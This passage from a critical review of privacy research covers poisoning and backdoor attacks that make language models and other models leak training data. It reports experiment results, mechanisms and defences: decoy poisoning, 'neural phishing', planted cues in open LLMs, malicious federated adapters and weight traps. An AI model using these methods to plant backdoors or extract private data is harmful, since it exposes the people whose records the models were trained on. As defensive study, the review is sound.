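which is zero when the two training steps point in exactly opposite directions. To compute the gradients, the attacker uses a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's, so they have to know or guess what that architecture is.

The third version concerns federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the changed parameters to a server, which averages them. The attacker is one of ten participants and trains only on decoys, using the altered loss function. The secret is in another participant's data.

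Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 secrets at once in nine language models. Six had 82 million to 355 million parameters. The other three were Llama models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned (trained further on a specialised dataset) by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They measured the probability that a model would continue the known words with the whole secret. If this probability exceeds 0.5, an attacker who asks twice has at least a 75% chance of seeing the secret. The table shows the share of secrets that exceeded 0.5 in four of the models.

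| Model | No poison | Attacker controls the loss | Attacker only adds data | One federated participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million) | 0% | 99% | 54% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The "no poison" column is for ordinary training. In federated training without an attacker, the highest figure for any model was 7%. The headline rate for the data-only version, 86%, matches the average share of secrets with a probability above 0.3 across the nine models. The attack also worked on models that read images. When the secrets were details from pictures of medical forms, 83% to 90% of them had a probability above 0.5 in the data-only version. The poisoned models did about as well on standard tests as the clean ones, so a developer who checks only for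 lost ability would probably not notice the poisoning.

These numbers are remarkable, and the data-only ones matter most because few attackers control a victim's loss function. But the experimental set-up helped the attacker in several ways.

One difficulty is that the attacker must place decoys "near" a secret they don't know. In the formal definition, the decoys come from the secret's neighbourhood, which for a Social Security number means numbers that differ from it in at most a few digits. An attacker would have to know most of the number already to write such decoys. In the experiments as described, however, when the attacker controls the loss, the decoys are the known words followed by random numbers. A random nine-digit number differs from the secret in about eight digits on average, so these decoys resemble the secret only in wording and format.

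This makes the attack more realistic, since the attacker doesn't need to know any part of the secret, but it weakens the explanation. A hundred random numbers are a negligible share of the billion possible ones, so making them less likely frees up almost no probability for the real number. The effect must come from how the model generalises from the decoys to other numbers, which the picture of a dip surrounded by high ground doesn't explain. For the data-only version, Al Mamun and colleagues again describe the decoys as coming from the secret's neighbourhood. If they meant this literally, those results depend on knowledge that no real attacker would have.

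The number of decoys also matters. In a test of the data-only version on a single secret in GPT-2 Small, 50 decoys raised the secret's probability from 0.002 to 0.09. With 100 decoys it reached 0.44, but with 500 or 1,000 it was lower again. Al Mamun and colleagues explain that too many decoys raise the loss around the secret too far. But a lower probability for the secret means that its own loss has also risen, so the extra decoys presumably make every number, including the real one, less likely after the words that precede the secret. Label-only membership attacks have the same weakness.

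An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train the model would have trouble finding the best number of decoys. The experiments tested all 100 secrets together, so 100 decoys for each came to about 10,000 records, compared with roughly 51,000 ordinary examples for the Llama models. An attacker with one target would need far fewer.

Repetition probably matters more than any of this. The secrets were artificial records that the researchers inserted, and the models trained on each one 20 times. In the federated experiments, participants trained for 10 passes in each of 80 rounds, so a secret could be repeated up to 800 times. Developers who fine-tune language models often stop after a few passes. The unpoisoned models trained for the same number of passes and leaked almost nothing, so the decoys clearly made a large difference. The experiments don't show whether decoys would still make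 a large difference after two or three passes.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested four defences against the federated version of the attack, all on GPT-2 Small. Two of them, m-Krum and FreqFed, failed to exclude the attacker. m-Krum keeps only the updates that are most similar to each other, and it kept the attacker's update even when it accepted only three out of ten. FreqFed looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates, but the attacker's looked like everyone else's. Mesas, which applies a series of statistical tests, excluded the attacker but also several honest participants. Only AlignIns, which checks whether each update points in an unusual direction compared with the combined update, excluded the attacker and nobody else, though an attacker who knew that the server used it might be able to adapt. Al Mamun and colleagues also tried the attack on models trained with differential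 privacy, which is discussed in its own section below.

### Knowing only the kind of text

An attacker often won't know the exact words before a secret. Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024), in *Teach LLMs to Phish*, developed an attack that needs only a rough idea of them. They call it neural phishing, and it has three stages:

1. The attacker gets some ordinary-looking sentences into the training data. Each ends with a phrase such as "credit card number is not:" and some made-up digits.
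2. Later, the developer trains the model on private text, such as company emails, that contains a real secret in a similar form.
3. The attacker prompts the model with text like the words before the secret, and the model continues with the real digits.

In most of the experiments, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on the Enron emails, to which they added a 12-digit secret twice. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model produced all 12 digits correctly, and they measured each success rate over at least 100 separately trained models. Without poison, they never extracted a secret.

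With 50 poisoned sentences on random everyday topics, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time, while a blind guess would succeed once in a trillion tries. In this test, the attacker didn't know whether the secret was a card number, a phone number or something else.

Using too many poisoned sentences without the word "not" made the attack less effective, because the model learned the attacker's false digits and produced those instead of the real ones. The researchers fixed this by adding "not" just before the false digits. The attack's success then kept rising as they added more poisoned sentences, up to 500, the most they tried.

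The attack succeeded much more often when the attacker knew roughly what kind of text would precede the secret. For example, an attacker might expect the secret to follow a short biography of the user, as it might in a chat service that asks people to describe themselves. Panda and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a biography of Alexander Hamilton and used it in the poison. This attack reached a success rate of 40%, although Hamilton's biography had little in common with the target's. When the poison used the target's own biography, the attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time with only 25 poisoned sentences. Panda and colleagues report success rates of 10% to 50% in their summary, but the highest rate in the experiments was about 80%.

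They think the attack works because the model learns to memorise whatever digits follow a certain kind of text. The best evidence is that the attacker did better after randomly changing details of the biography in the prompt, such as the name, job and city. If the model had only learned to link one particular passage to one particular number, these changes should have made the attack worse. The result also means that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's details when querying the model. An attacker who uses the wrong name may not learn whose number the model has revealed, but this hardly matters to someone who wants to use a stolen card.

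It is less clear why a few dozen sentences would teach a model to memorise. Panda and colleagues found that larger models leaked more, among sizes from 1.4 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, as did models trained longer on ordinary text before training on the poison. Their explanation is that a model that already predicts ordinary text well can learn the secret faster. This fits the results, but it concerns how easily a model memorises in general rather than what the poison changes.

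The success rates understate the danger in one respect. When the attack failed, the model often still got the first six to nine digits right and then repeated them. An attacker with nine correct digits out of 12 has only 1,000 possibilities left, and a card number's built-in checksum would cut these to about 100.

In other respects, the rates overstate how often most real attacks would succeed. The secret appeared twice in the private data. When it appeared only once, the success rate dropped by about 20 percentage points, often to less than half. With 21-digit secrets, the attack succeeded almost 20% of the time if the secret appeared twice and at most 1% of the time if it appeared once.

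The researchers also assumed that the attacker could query the model after every training step, and so could extract the secret right after the model trained on it. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. When they made the attacker wait, the model could still reproduce the secret after hundreds of further steps, but the success rate fell to zero after 1,000. If a developer trained for 5,000 steps and went through the data once, only secrets in roughly the last fifth of the data would be at risk.

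The models retained the poison longer than the secret. In most experiments, Panda and colleagues added the poison during fine-tuning, shortly before the secret, which an attacker could only do with access to a company's private data. An outsider would find it much easier to put text on the web and wait for a crawler to collect it for a model's pretraining data. To imitate the web-based attack, the researchers took one model that was a third of the way through pretraining and another that had finished. They trained each on 50 poisoned sentences, then on clean Wikipedia text, and finally on the secret.

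After 10,000 steps of training on clean text, the attack still succeeded about 30% of the time on the first model and almost 10% on the second. (One caption in the paper gives 100,000 steps.) So poison on a web page could plausibly help expose secrets that another company adds much later. But commercial models go through far more training than this between training on a web page and training on a customer's data, and the test provides little evidence about whether the effect would last that long.

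The poison has to come before the secret in the training data. If it comes afterwards and resembles the secret too closely, training on it may make the model forget the secret. An attacker who contributes to the same dataset as the victim can't control this order, because developers normally shuffle the data.

### Knowing only the subject

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) assume an attacker who has no particular target and knows only the subject of the private text. The victim is a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on questions and answers from many contributors. The attacker is one of these contributors and wants to recover the questions that the others submitted.

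The attacker submits two exchanges for each question they contribute. The first is an ordinary question with its answer. The second is a request such as "Please provide a question about" followed by a topic, with the same question as the reply. The model learns from the second kind to respond to a request for a question by repeating one from its training data. The attacker hopes it will also do this for topics they didn't poison and reveal other people's questions.

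After the company releases the model, the attacker asks it for questions on a few hundred topics, such as prime numbers or sorting algorithms, and collects many replies for each. The attacker needs only the text of the replies, not confidence scores. To avoid wasting queries, they gradually drop topics whose replies another language model can easily predict, since those replies are probably generic questions that the released model made up. Dropping these topics improved the attack slightly.

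Furukawa and Oprea tested four models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters on OpenMathInstruct, a dataset of mathematics problems, and AceReason, a dataset of mathematics and coding problems. They fine-tuned each model on about 5,000 clean examples for three passes. They counted another contributor's question as extracted if at least one reply reproduced it with no more than about a fifth or a quarter of the characters changed. The table compares the share of questions extracted without poison and with 50 poisoned examples.

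| Model | OpenMathInstruct, clean | With poison | AceReason, clean | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.84% | 4.55% | 1.19% | 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31% | 2.79% | 1.90% | 5.85% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1.85% | 3.15% | 1.21% | 5.97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.38% | 8.84% | 1.84% | 2.28% |

Poisoning raised the extraction rate for the largest model on OpenMathInstruct to 3.71 times the clean rate, exposing about 450 questions instead of 120. Furukawa and Oprea lead with this figure, although the relative increase was larger for Mistral on AceReason, at 4.9 times. Extraction barely changed for some other pairs of model and dataset, and it fell for one. No model was consistently vulnerable. With poisoning, Llama leaked three times as much on AceReason but only a fifth more on OpenMathInstruct, while the larger Qwen model showed nearly the reverse.

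Some of this unevenness may be chance. Furukawa and Oprea report both 2.77% and 3.18% for what seems to be the same test, Llama on OpenMathInstruct with 100 poisoned examples. Differences of half a percentage point therefore probably mean little, but increases of four or more points are hard to explain by chance.

The attack was less successful on Finance Alpaca, a collection of short general and financial questions. The attacker requested these questions by their opening word rather than by topic. With 100 poisoned examples, extraction increased for Llama and Mistral but fell for both Qwen models. Results for short, common questions are also hard to interpret, because a model can produce similar questions without having trained on them.

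The attacker doesn't seem to need more poison for larger datasets. Furukawa and Oprea kept the number of poisoned examples at 100 while increasing the clean data from 2,500 to 10,000 examples. For the smaller Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct, the extraction rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5%. Without poison, the rate was 0.9% with the largest dataset, so poisoning multiplied it by about eight. They tested this on only two pairs of model and dataset, and 10,000 examples is a small collection. But if the pattern holds, a company can't protect its contributors just by collecting more data.

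The attack also recovers more when the attacker makes more queries. The main results used an average of 100 replies per topic. With 1,000, the attack recovered 19% of the OpenMathInstruct questions from the smaller Qwen model. With the standard 100 replies and 100 poisoned examples, it recovered more than a backdoor planted by a malicious model supplier did (described in the next section).

The attacker had a large advantage in these tests because their questions came from the same dataset as everyone else's, so they matched the victim's data in style and difficulty. A real attacker would have to write or find questions that similar.

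Furukawa and Oprea also tested a weaker attacker who can only chat with a model whose company saves conversations for later training. The attacker asks the model to write a question on a topic, then asks that question in a new conversation. The model writes every reply, so the attacker controls only half of the poisoned data. The rate of almost-verbatim extraction was higher than without poison in all eight pairs, but only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. For the larger Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct, the rate reached 3.5%, compared with 8.4% for an attacker who submits both sides of the exchange. Chatbot-written questions may be too repetitive, or too unlike real users' questions, to work as well.

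The attacker's gains are also limited. The extraction rate counts how many real questions appear somewhere among tens of thousands of replies, not whether the attacker can tell them from invented ones. An attacker who wants to copy the company's model doesn't need to tell them apart, because they can send all the questions back to it and train on the answers. But poisoning helped little with this in the two cases tested, because copies made from questions extracted without it were already nearly as good.

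The danger to individuals depends on what people ask. Mathematics problems reveal nothing personal, whereas questions to a medical or legal chatbot could include a person's symptoms or an account of their divorce. It's unclear whether the attack would work as well on medical or legal questions, since they vary more than mathematics problems do.

### Filtering the data, and training only on answers

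The simplest filter removes duplicates. It should work well against 64 identical copies of a passage, but an attacker can vary the wording. Panda and colleagues changed ten words at random in each poisoned sentence, so that all 100 were different, and the attack still worked.

Furukawa and Oprea tested four more sophisticated filters on a mixture of 5,040 clean and 100 poisoned examples from OpenMathInstruct. Three were anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal text looks like and flag the most unusual examples. The fourth was a language model told to reject any example that was off-topic, unresponsive, harmful or a threat to privacy. They scored each filter by its F1, which combines the share of poisoned examples it catches with the share of examples it flags that are poisoned. A perfect filter has an F1 of 1.

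The best detector had an F1 of 0.378 when it was given only the replies. It caught 39% of the poison, but 63% of what it flagged was clean. The language model detector caught 4%, and most of the other set-ups caught nothing. These filters search for strange or harmful text, so they miss poison that looks ordinary, such as a request for an algebra question followed by an algebra question.

A different filter could still detect the poison in the version where the attacker submits both sides of the exchange. The attacker uses only five topics, so each request appears many times with different replies. Each reply also appears elsewhere in the data as somebody's question. A developer could search for replies that match other records' questions, which none of the four filters does. The attacker could respond by rewording the requests and leaving out the ordinary exchange, but nobody knows how much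 that would weaken the attack.

A developer can protect secrets with a fixed format, such as card numbers, more directly by deleting anything in that format before training. This removes the real secret along with any decoys. Deletion is harder for secrets with no fixed format, such as passwords, and impossible for the questions in Furukawa and Oprea's attack, because the developer wants to train on them.

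Changing how the model trains on those questions helped more than the filters did. In the main experiments, the model learned to predict both the questions and the answers. A developer can instead compute the loss only on the answers, so the model still receives each question as input but is not trained to produce it. Many developers already do this, since chatbots are meant to answer questions.

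With 100 poisoned examples, training only on answers cut extraction from 6.5% to 1.7% for the smaller Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct, and from 6.1% to 0.8% for Llama on AceReason. Poisoning still slightly increased almost-verbatim extraction in three of the four model-dataset pairs, and in all four under a looser measure that also counts paraphrased questions. Part of the remaining leak may come from answers that restate the question. A company that trains only on answers is therefore much less exposed to this attack, unless the secrets are in the answers.

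### Comparing the four attacks

| | What the attacker can do | What they must know | Poison | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Add text, sometimes choose the words before the secret, and see the model's loss on each possible code | At least the last few words before the secret | 64 copies per secret | The rank of a six-digit code |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Add data, change the loss function, or take part in federated training | The exact words before the secret, and the model's architecture if they only add data | About 100 decoys per secret | Identity and card numbers |
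| Panda and colleagues | Add text before the model sees the secret, then read its replies | Roughly what kind of text precedes the secret, or nothing for a weaker attack | Usually 25 to 100 sentences | A number of up to 21 digits |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Contribute examples, then read the model's replies | The subject of the dataset | 50 to 200 examples | Other contributors' questions |

The success rates of these attacks aren't comparable, because they measure different things. Tramèr and colleagues count guesses, and their model may never write out the code it ranks highly. Al Mamun and colleagues count secrets whose probability passes a threshold after many passes over the data. Panda and colleagues count exact 12-digit matches and let the attacker query the model at the best moment. Furukawa and Oprea measure the share of an entire dataset that leaks to an attacker with no specific target.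 A rate of 9% in their experiment means that hundreds of questions leaked from a single model, while a rate of 10% in Panda and colleagues' means that one secret leaked from one model in ten.

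## Experiments with a malicious model supplier, training code or federated participant

Most people who train a model depend on models or code that others made. A hospital might download a language model, fine-tune it with someone else's training code, or join a federated project in which a server sends out the model. An attacker who supplies any of these doesn't need to get examples into the hospital's data, so filtering that data won't protect the hospital. The attacker can also do things that someone who can only poison data can't, such as setting individual weights.

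Of these suppliers, whoever writes the training code has the most power, because that code runs on the private data. A federated server chooses the model that participants train and receives their updates. Someone who publishes a pre-trained model can change it only once, before a customer fine-tunes it. Afterwards, the publisher may be able to read the new weights or only query the model.

### Training code that hides data in the model

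Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, considered a company that uses a stranger's program to train a model on private data. The program runs on a machine that cannot contact the stranger, who sees neither the data nor the training. Online marketplaces already offered training programs on similar terms. Only the model leaves the machine, and the company checks its accuracy before publishing it or putting it online. The paper showed that the program can still leak data by hiding it in the model.

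If the attacker can later download the model, the training code can overwrite the least significant bits of each parameter after training, since accuracy hardly depends on them. Overwriting 16 bits per parameter in a network with 460,000 parameters, the size used for CIFAR-10, makes room for about 900 of its training pictures in greyscale.

Two other methods hide the data during training. One adds a term to the loss that makes the parameters correlate with secret values, such as the brightness of pixels. The other turns the secret into bits and stores each one in the sign of a parameter, using the penalty

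(λ / ℓ) × Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ),

where θᵢ is a parameter, sᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, ℓ is the number of parameters and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero for every parameter that already has the right sign. To the company, both terms could pass for ordinary regularisation. By storing data in the parameters, Song and colleagues made a text classifier that gave away 70% of its 10,000 training documents and was as accurate as a normal one.

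If the attacker can only query the model, the program adds made-up examples, such as pictures that are black except for one pixel, and stores the secret in their labels. A classifier that sorts faces into male and female has two labels, so each made-up picture stores one bit. The attacker later generates the same pictures, has the model classify them and reads the bits from the predicted labels. At 8 bits per pixel, a greyscale face of 50 by 50 pixels would take 20,000 queries. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from such a classifier.

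This last method is a form of data poisoning, because the program adds examples and leaves the training algorithm alone. An ordinary poisoner doesn't know the victim's data, but this program reads the data and copies it into the labels, so the attacker has nothing to infer. The results show how much spare capacity a model has for storing data, but they are little help in judging the threat from attackers who can't run code on the victim's data.

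### Federated servers that read their participants' updates

Participants in federated learning send the server only their changes to the model, but in 2019 Milad Nasr, Reza Shokri and Amir Houmansadr showed that one participant can still find out whether another has a particular record. The attacker raises the shared model's loss on that record. If another participant has it, their training soon pulls the loss back down. The federated version of Al Mamun and colleagues' attack also relies on one malicious participant. A malicious server can do more, because it chooses the weights from which everyone starts. In 2021, Franziska Boenisch and colleagues showed that a server can set these weights so that the participants' updates contain individual training examples.

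The server can recover an example from the way training changes a basic unit of a neural network. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a number called the bias. If the total is positive, the example activates the unit, which outputs the total. Otherwise the unit outputs zero. When an example activates the unit, plain gradient descent changes the bias by some factor and each weight by that factor times the matching input. Suppose the inputs are 5, 3 and 8 and the factor is 0.2. The weights change by 1, 0.6 and 1.6 and the bias by 0.2, so dividing each weight change by the bias change gives back 5, 3 and 8. If two examples in the same batch activate the unit, the division gives a blend of both.

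*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models with an attack called NeuroImprint. The attack had to overcome two obstacles. Developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW, an algorithm in which each step depends on earlier ones, so the division fails once several examples have changed a unit. Participants may also use secure aggregation, which masks each update with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are added together, so the server can recover only the total.

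NeuroImprint hides in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that participants train while leaving the rest of the model frozen. The adapter sits beside the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and has four parts:

1. A first layer shortens the lists, for example from 768 numbers per token to 64 in BERT, an older language model.
2. A memorising layer joins the lists for all of an example's tokens and multiplies the result by the same random weights in every neuron, which gives each example a single score. Each neuron has a different bias, so that it covers a different range of scores. The attacker uses a similar public dataset to choose ranges that are equally likely to contain an example.
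3. A custom activation function switches a neuron on only for scores in its own range. Ideally, only one example ever changes a given neuron, so the server can undo the change even with AdamW.
4. A last layer adds the same number to every feature of every token. The model then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the average, so the addition cancels out.

After training, the server finds how each neuron changed, does the division, and looks up the tokens that match the recovered lists. To single out one victim, it sends everyone else an adapter whose ranges are so high that almost no example falls into them. The other participants then hardly change the memorising layer, so the server can read the victim's update from the total.

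In the main test, ten participants each trained for a single pass on 800 examples, and the victim's adapter had 2,000 memorising neurons. Across four models and four datasets, Shi and colleagues recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's examples, though their summary gives 59% to 79%. These rates are roughly what chance would predict, since about 67% of examples would have a range to themselves if 800 fell at random into 2,000 equally likely ranges. An attacker could recover more by adding neurons.

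The quality of the recovered text depended on the training algorithm. Shi and colleagues scored how close each reconstruction was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Average scores were 0.95 or higher with plain gradient descent but between 0.52 and 0.93 with AdamW, whose first step preserves little more than the sign of each gradient value. In one AdamW example, a passage about Beyoncé kept its main facts but had odd substitutes for many small words. The text recovered from GPT-2 on mathematics problems, which had the lowest score, was presumably much worse. The attack also recovered fewer examples when the public dataset was unlike the victim's, with about 25% recovered in the worst case.

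A participant who checks only the model's performance would probably miss the attack. GPT-2's accuracy on a news-classification task differed by at most about one percentage point with and without it. Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that the adapter has no effect on the rest of the model, but this can't be true throughout training. If the adapter's output never affected the loss, training would not change the memorising neurons and the server would have nothing to read. The proof also doesn't cover the Qwen and Llama models they attacked, which use normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean.

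A participant who inspects the adapter should easily detect the attack. All the neurons in the memorising layer start with identical weights, their biases follow a regular order, and the activation function is non-standard. Shi and colleagues recommend looking for the repeated weights and unusual biases, and expect that disguising them would make the attack less effective. Participants could also compare the adapters they received, since the victim's differs from the others.

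Participants could also accept only LoRA adapters, a popular type that represents its changes with far fewer numbers. Using LoRA in the rest of the model didn't weaken the attack, but the memorising layer needs more detail than LoRA can store. NeuroImprint is therefore mostly a danger to participants who run whatever the server sends them.

### Pre-trained models that trap fine-tuning data

The supplier of a pre-trained model gets no updates from customers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) studied what the supplier can learn from the fine-tuned weights, for instance if a customer publishes them. The division described above works after one training step, but a customer trains for thousands of steps, and later examples would blend with the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed a "data trap", a unit that captures one example and then switches itself off.

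The attacker sets the unit's bias so that only about one example in 1,000 activates it. The unit's output is then multiplied by a very large number on its way to the final layer, where it makes the model extremely confident in an arbitrary class. That class is usually wrong, so training makes a large correction. If the trap has captured an example *x̂*, its total for any later example *x* becomes

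new total = old total − *c* × (*x̂* · *x* + 1),

where *c* is the size of the correction and *x̂* · *x* is the sum of the products of matching inputs. Pixel values are never negative, so the part in brackets is always at least 1. If *c* is large enough, the new total is below zero for every normal example. The trap then outputs zero, and training no longer changes it. When the attacker obtains the finished model, they compare the trap's weights and bias with the original values and divide as before.

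The trap fails if the arbitrary class happens to be correct. The correction then goes in the opposite direction, so the trap opens wider and captures a mixture of examples. With random guessing, one trap in ten fails this way on a task with ten classes, and one in 100 on a task with 100.

Feng and Tramèr first put 64 traps in a small network and fine-tuned it on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the pictures they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. They then attacked two larger models, BERT and a vision transformer, which process an input as a sequence of tokens. Separate traps might therefore capture words from different sentences. They solved this by computing a shared key from all the tokens in an input and building groups of traps that respond to the same key. The vision transformer yielded recognisable greyscale pictures from a collection with 101 categories. BERT,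 fine-tuned to classify questions, yielded nearly perfect sentences such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?"

The attack recovered dozens of examples from datasets of thousands. This is a small share, but the attacker gets the content itself without knowing anything about it beforehand.

The traps also damage the model. The vision transformer with traps was 83% accurate on its new task, compared with 95% for the ordinary version. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could make up for this by starting with a more capable model, but they report only the runs in which the model stayed usable. They also assumed that customers retrain all the weights of a classifier with plain gradient descent, whereas Shi and colleagues say that people who fine-tune language models now mostly use AdamW and adapters. The traps are good evidence that finished weights can contain exact copies of private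 data, but the attack would need more work to threaten a typical customer.

In a very simple network, an attacker can read the traps without seeing the weights by querying the model with artificial inputs, including values no real picture could have, to find the exact point at which a trap switches on. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 photograph this way with fewer than 10,000 queries. They also built a trap for a single known record that reveals with certainty whether that record was in the training data. The next section describes how well this trap works against differential privacy.

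### Pre-trained models that expose chosen records

Another paper with the main title *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) assumes a supplier who can only query the fine-tuned model and see its confidence scores. The supplier has a list of targets and wants to know which are in the customer's data. Before releasing the model, the supplier trains it a little further to shift its loss on the targets.

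For CLIP, a model that links images with text, the supplier raises the loss on the targets by minimising

α × (average loss on ordinary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on targets),

where α sets how much weight ordinary performance gets. Targets in the customer's data then drop to a low loss during fine-tuning, and the others stay higher. Mislabelled copies of a photograph expose it for much the same reason.

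Raising the loss was much less effective for language models, perhaps because their loss is harder to raise as far. Wen and colleagues therefore changed the minus sign to a plus to lower the loss instead, so the model memorises every target before release. Fine-tuning then reinforces the targets in the customer's data, while the model gradually forgets the others.

This does not contradict the finding in *Truth Serum* that adding correct copies of a target makes membership harder to detect. A poisoner's copies stay in the training data to the end, whereas the supplier's are gone by the time fine-tuning starts, so only the customer's data can reinforce what the model memorized.

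The table shows the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Model and records | Ordinary model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, invented contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, more varied personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented diagnoses | 2.4% | 93.3% |

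After fine-tuning, the tampered CLIP models were at most about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary ones, and the tampered language models predicted text at least as well. The attack on language models probably worked better than it would in practice, because each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. The main GPT-Neo model was also small, with 125 million parameters, although the attack worked on models with up to 2.7 billion.

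The tampering also exposed records that weren't on the supplier's list. For the more varied personal details, the attack found 66% of the members among other records of the same kind, so a supplier may not need to know in advance exactly whose records to look for.

Customers can weaken the attack by fine-tuning with methods that use fewer computing resources. On the same personal details, the rate fell from 87% to 33% with LoRA, and to 5% with a version of LoRA that stores the model's weights with only four bits each. The 5% rate was still three times the rate for an ordinary model fine-tuned in the same way. Rounding the weights to four bits after fine-tuning cut the rate to 15%, and revealing only the five highest probabilities cut it to 45%. Most of these measures made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

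### A secret cue for repeating users' questions

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole questions from a company's private fine-tuning data. Their attacker publishes an open language model, which the company fine-tunes on private pairs of questions and answers. The attacker, who can only query the fine-tuned model, then tries to get it to repeat the questions.

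PreCurious, a 2024 attack by Ruixuan Liu and colleagues, had already used a tampered language model to extract fine-tuning text. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it targets continuous text rather than conversations and needs extra data from the customer's task to work well.

Zhang and colleagues' supplier prepares the model as follows:

1. Take a set of ordinary questions and answers, such as one might use to train any chatbot.
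2. For each question, write a secret cue that asks for a question from the training data beginning with a certain word, say "What". Train the model to respond with the actual question.
3. Train it to say that it has seen no such question when none begins with the requested word.
4. Mix in the ordinary questions and answers, so the model remains a good chatbot.

The company's fine-tuning doesn't remove this behavior. The model has learned to respond to the cue by writing what a user would write, instead of an answer. When the company trains the model on new questions, its predictions of what users write change, and so do its responses to the cue. Zhang and colleagues compared the words that followed "Please" when they used the cue with the words that followed it when the model continued a user's message. The two distributions were much closer in the tampered model than in an ordinary one.

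They tested models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 general or financial questions for five passes. The attacker didn't know the questions' opening words, but could guess the common ones from public datasets. The 50 most common words covered 88% of the general questions and 96% of the financial ones. The attacker collected 2,000 responses for each word that seemed to work, and recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many questions began with it, the rate reached 94.9% for the largest model.

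These top figures overstate the difference the tampering makes, because an ordinary model also repeats some questions when asked. When Furukawa and Oprea compared their topic-based poisoning with this attack on a 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered 40% of the questions with tampering and 9% without. The collected responses also include many invented questions, and the attacker often can't tell which are real.

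Zhang and colleagues report that the attack works just as well when the company's data consists of mathematics problems, which look very different from the supplier's training questions. But their table for this test has the same numbers as the table for financial questions, so the numbers may have been copied by mistake. Another experiment in the paper gives better support, with an average of 51% of each response matching the beginning of a real mathematics question.

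The supplier also needs to know which companies used the tampered model. Many companies disclose which model they used, but the supplier can check by training the model before release to answer a meaningless string, such as "asdfg", with another meaningless string. After fine-tuning, models still gave the planted answer 81% to 99% of the time.

Most of the defences tested failed. Training for more passes over the data made the attack stronger, because the model memorised the questions better. LoRA, rounding the weights to eight bits and extra safety training made little difference. Differential privacy stopped the attack but made the model much worse at mathematics.

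A company could also test a downloaded model by fine-tuning it and asking it to repeat its training questions. When the supplier's cue was in plain English, a differently worded request recovered 27% of the questions, compared with 5% from an ordinary model, so the tampering was fairly easy to detect. But when the supplier used a nonsense cue, such as "abc ijk xyz" followed by the opening word, the company's test recovered only 6%, while the supplier still recovered 36%.

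Training the model to predict only the answers weakened Zhang and colleagues' attack, as it did Furukawa and Oprea's. Zhang and colleagues' customers had trained it to predict both the questions and the answers, which is the default in a popular fine-tuning library. When they trained it on only the answers, the average match between a response and a real question fell from 30% to 5%, below the 13% for an ordinary model trained on both. Zhang and colleagues describe training on the questions as a condition for the attack and don't present answer-only training as a defence, but it seems to be the best protection they found.

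### Can customers rely on trusted sources?

Customers could avoid most of these attacks by taking models and code only from sources they trust, but untrusted ones are easy to get. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted over 500,000 of them and let anyone with an account upload more. An attacker could download a well-known model, tamper with it and upload it again. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the open sharing of adapters and merged models as commonplace. Someone who merges several models may unknowingly pass on a backdoor.

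This is evidence that untrusted models are widely available, but it doesn't show how often organisations fine-tune them on sensitive data, which matters more for the size of the risk. A hospital with a security team is presumably more likely than a hobbyist to download a model directly from its maker.

For customers who do want the original, Wen and colleagues recommend checksums, short codes computed from a file. If the maker publishes the checksum, anyone can verify that their copy is unaltered. File formats that can't contain executable code help against other attacks but not this one, because the tampering is in the weights.

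A checksum doesn't help if the maker is dishonest, as in Zhang and colleagues' scenario. A well-known company would risk its reputation by planting a backdoor, but an employee might do it without the company's knowledge. This kind of backdoor would also be harder for customers to spot than NeuroImprint's repeated weights, because it is created by ordinary training and leaves no obvious pattern in the weights.

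Participants in federated learning have less choice, since joining a project means using its server. Many keep their data on their own machines because they don't want to trust the server with it. If they have to trust the server not to send a malicious adapter, they lose much of the protection they joined for, unless they inspect what it sends.

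## Differential privacy: the guarantee, audits and attempts to defeat it

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, and some stopped one attack but not the next. Differential privacy, by contrast, is mathematically proven to limit what anyone can learn about one training record from the finished model, whatever method they use. A number, ε (epsilon), sets how strict the limit is. A small ε gives strong protection but usually a less accurate model, so the dispute is mostly about how large ε can safely be.

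### The guarantee

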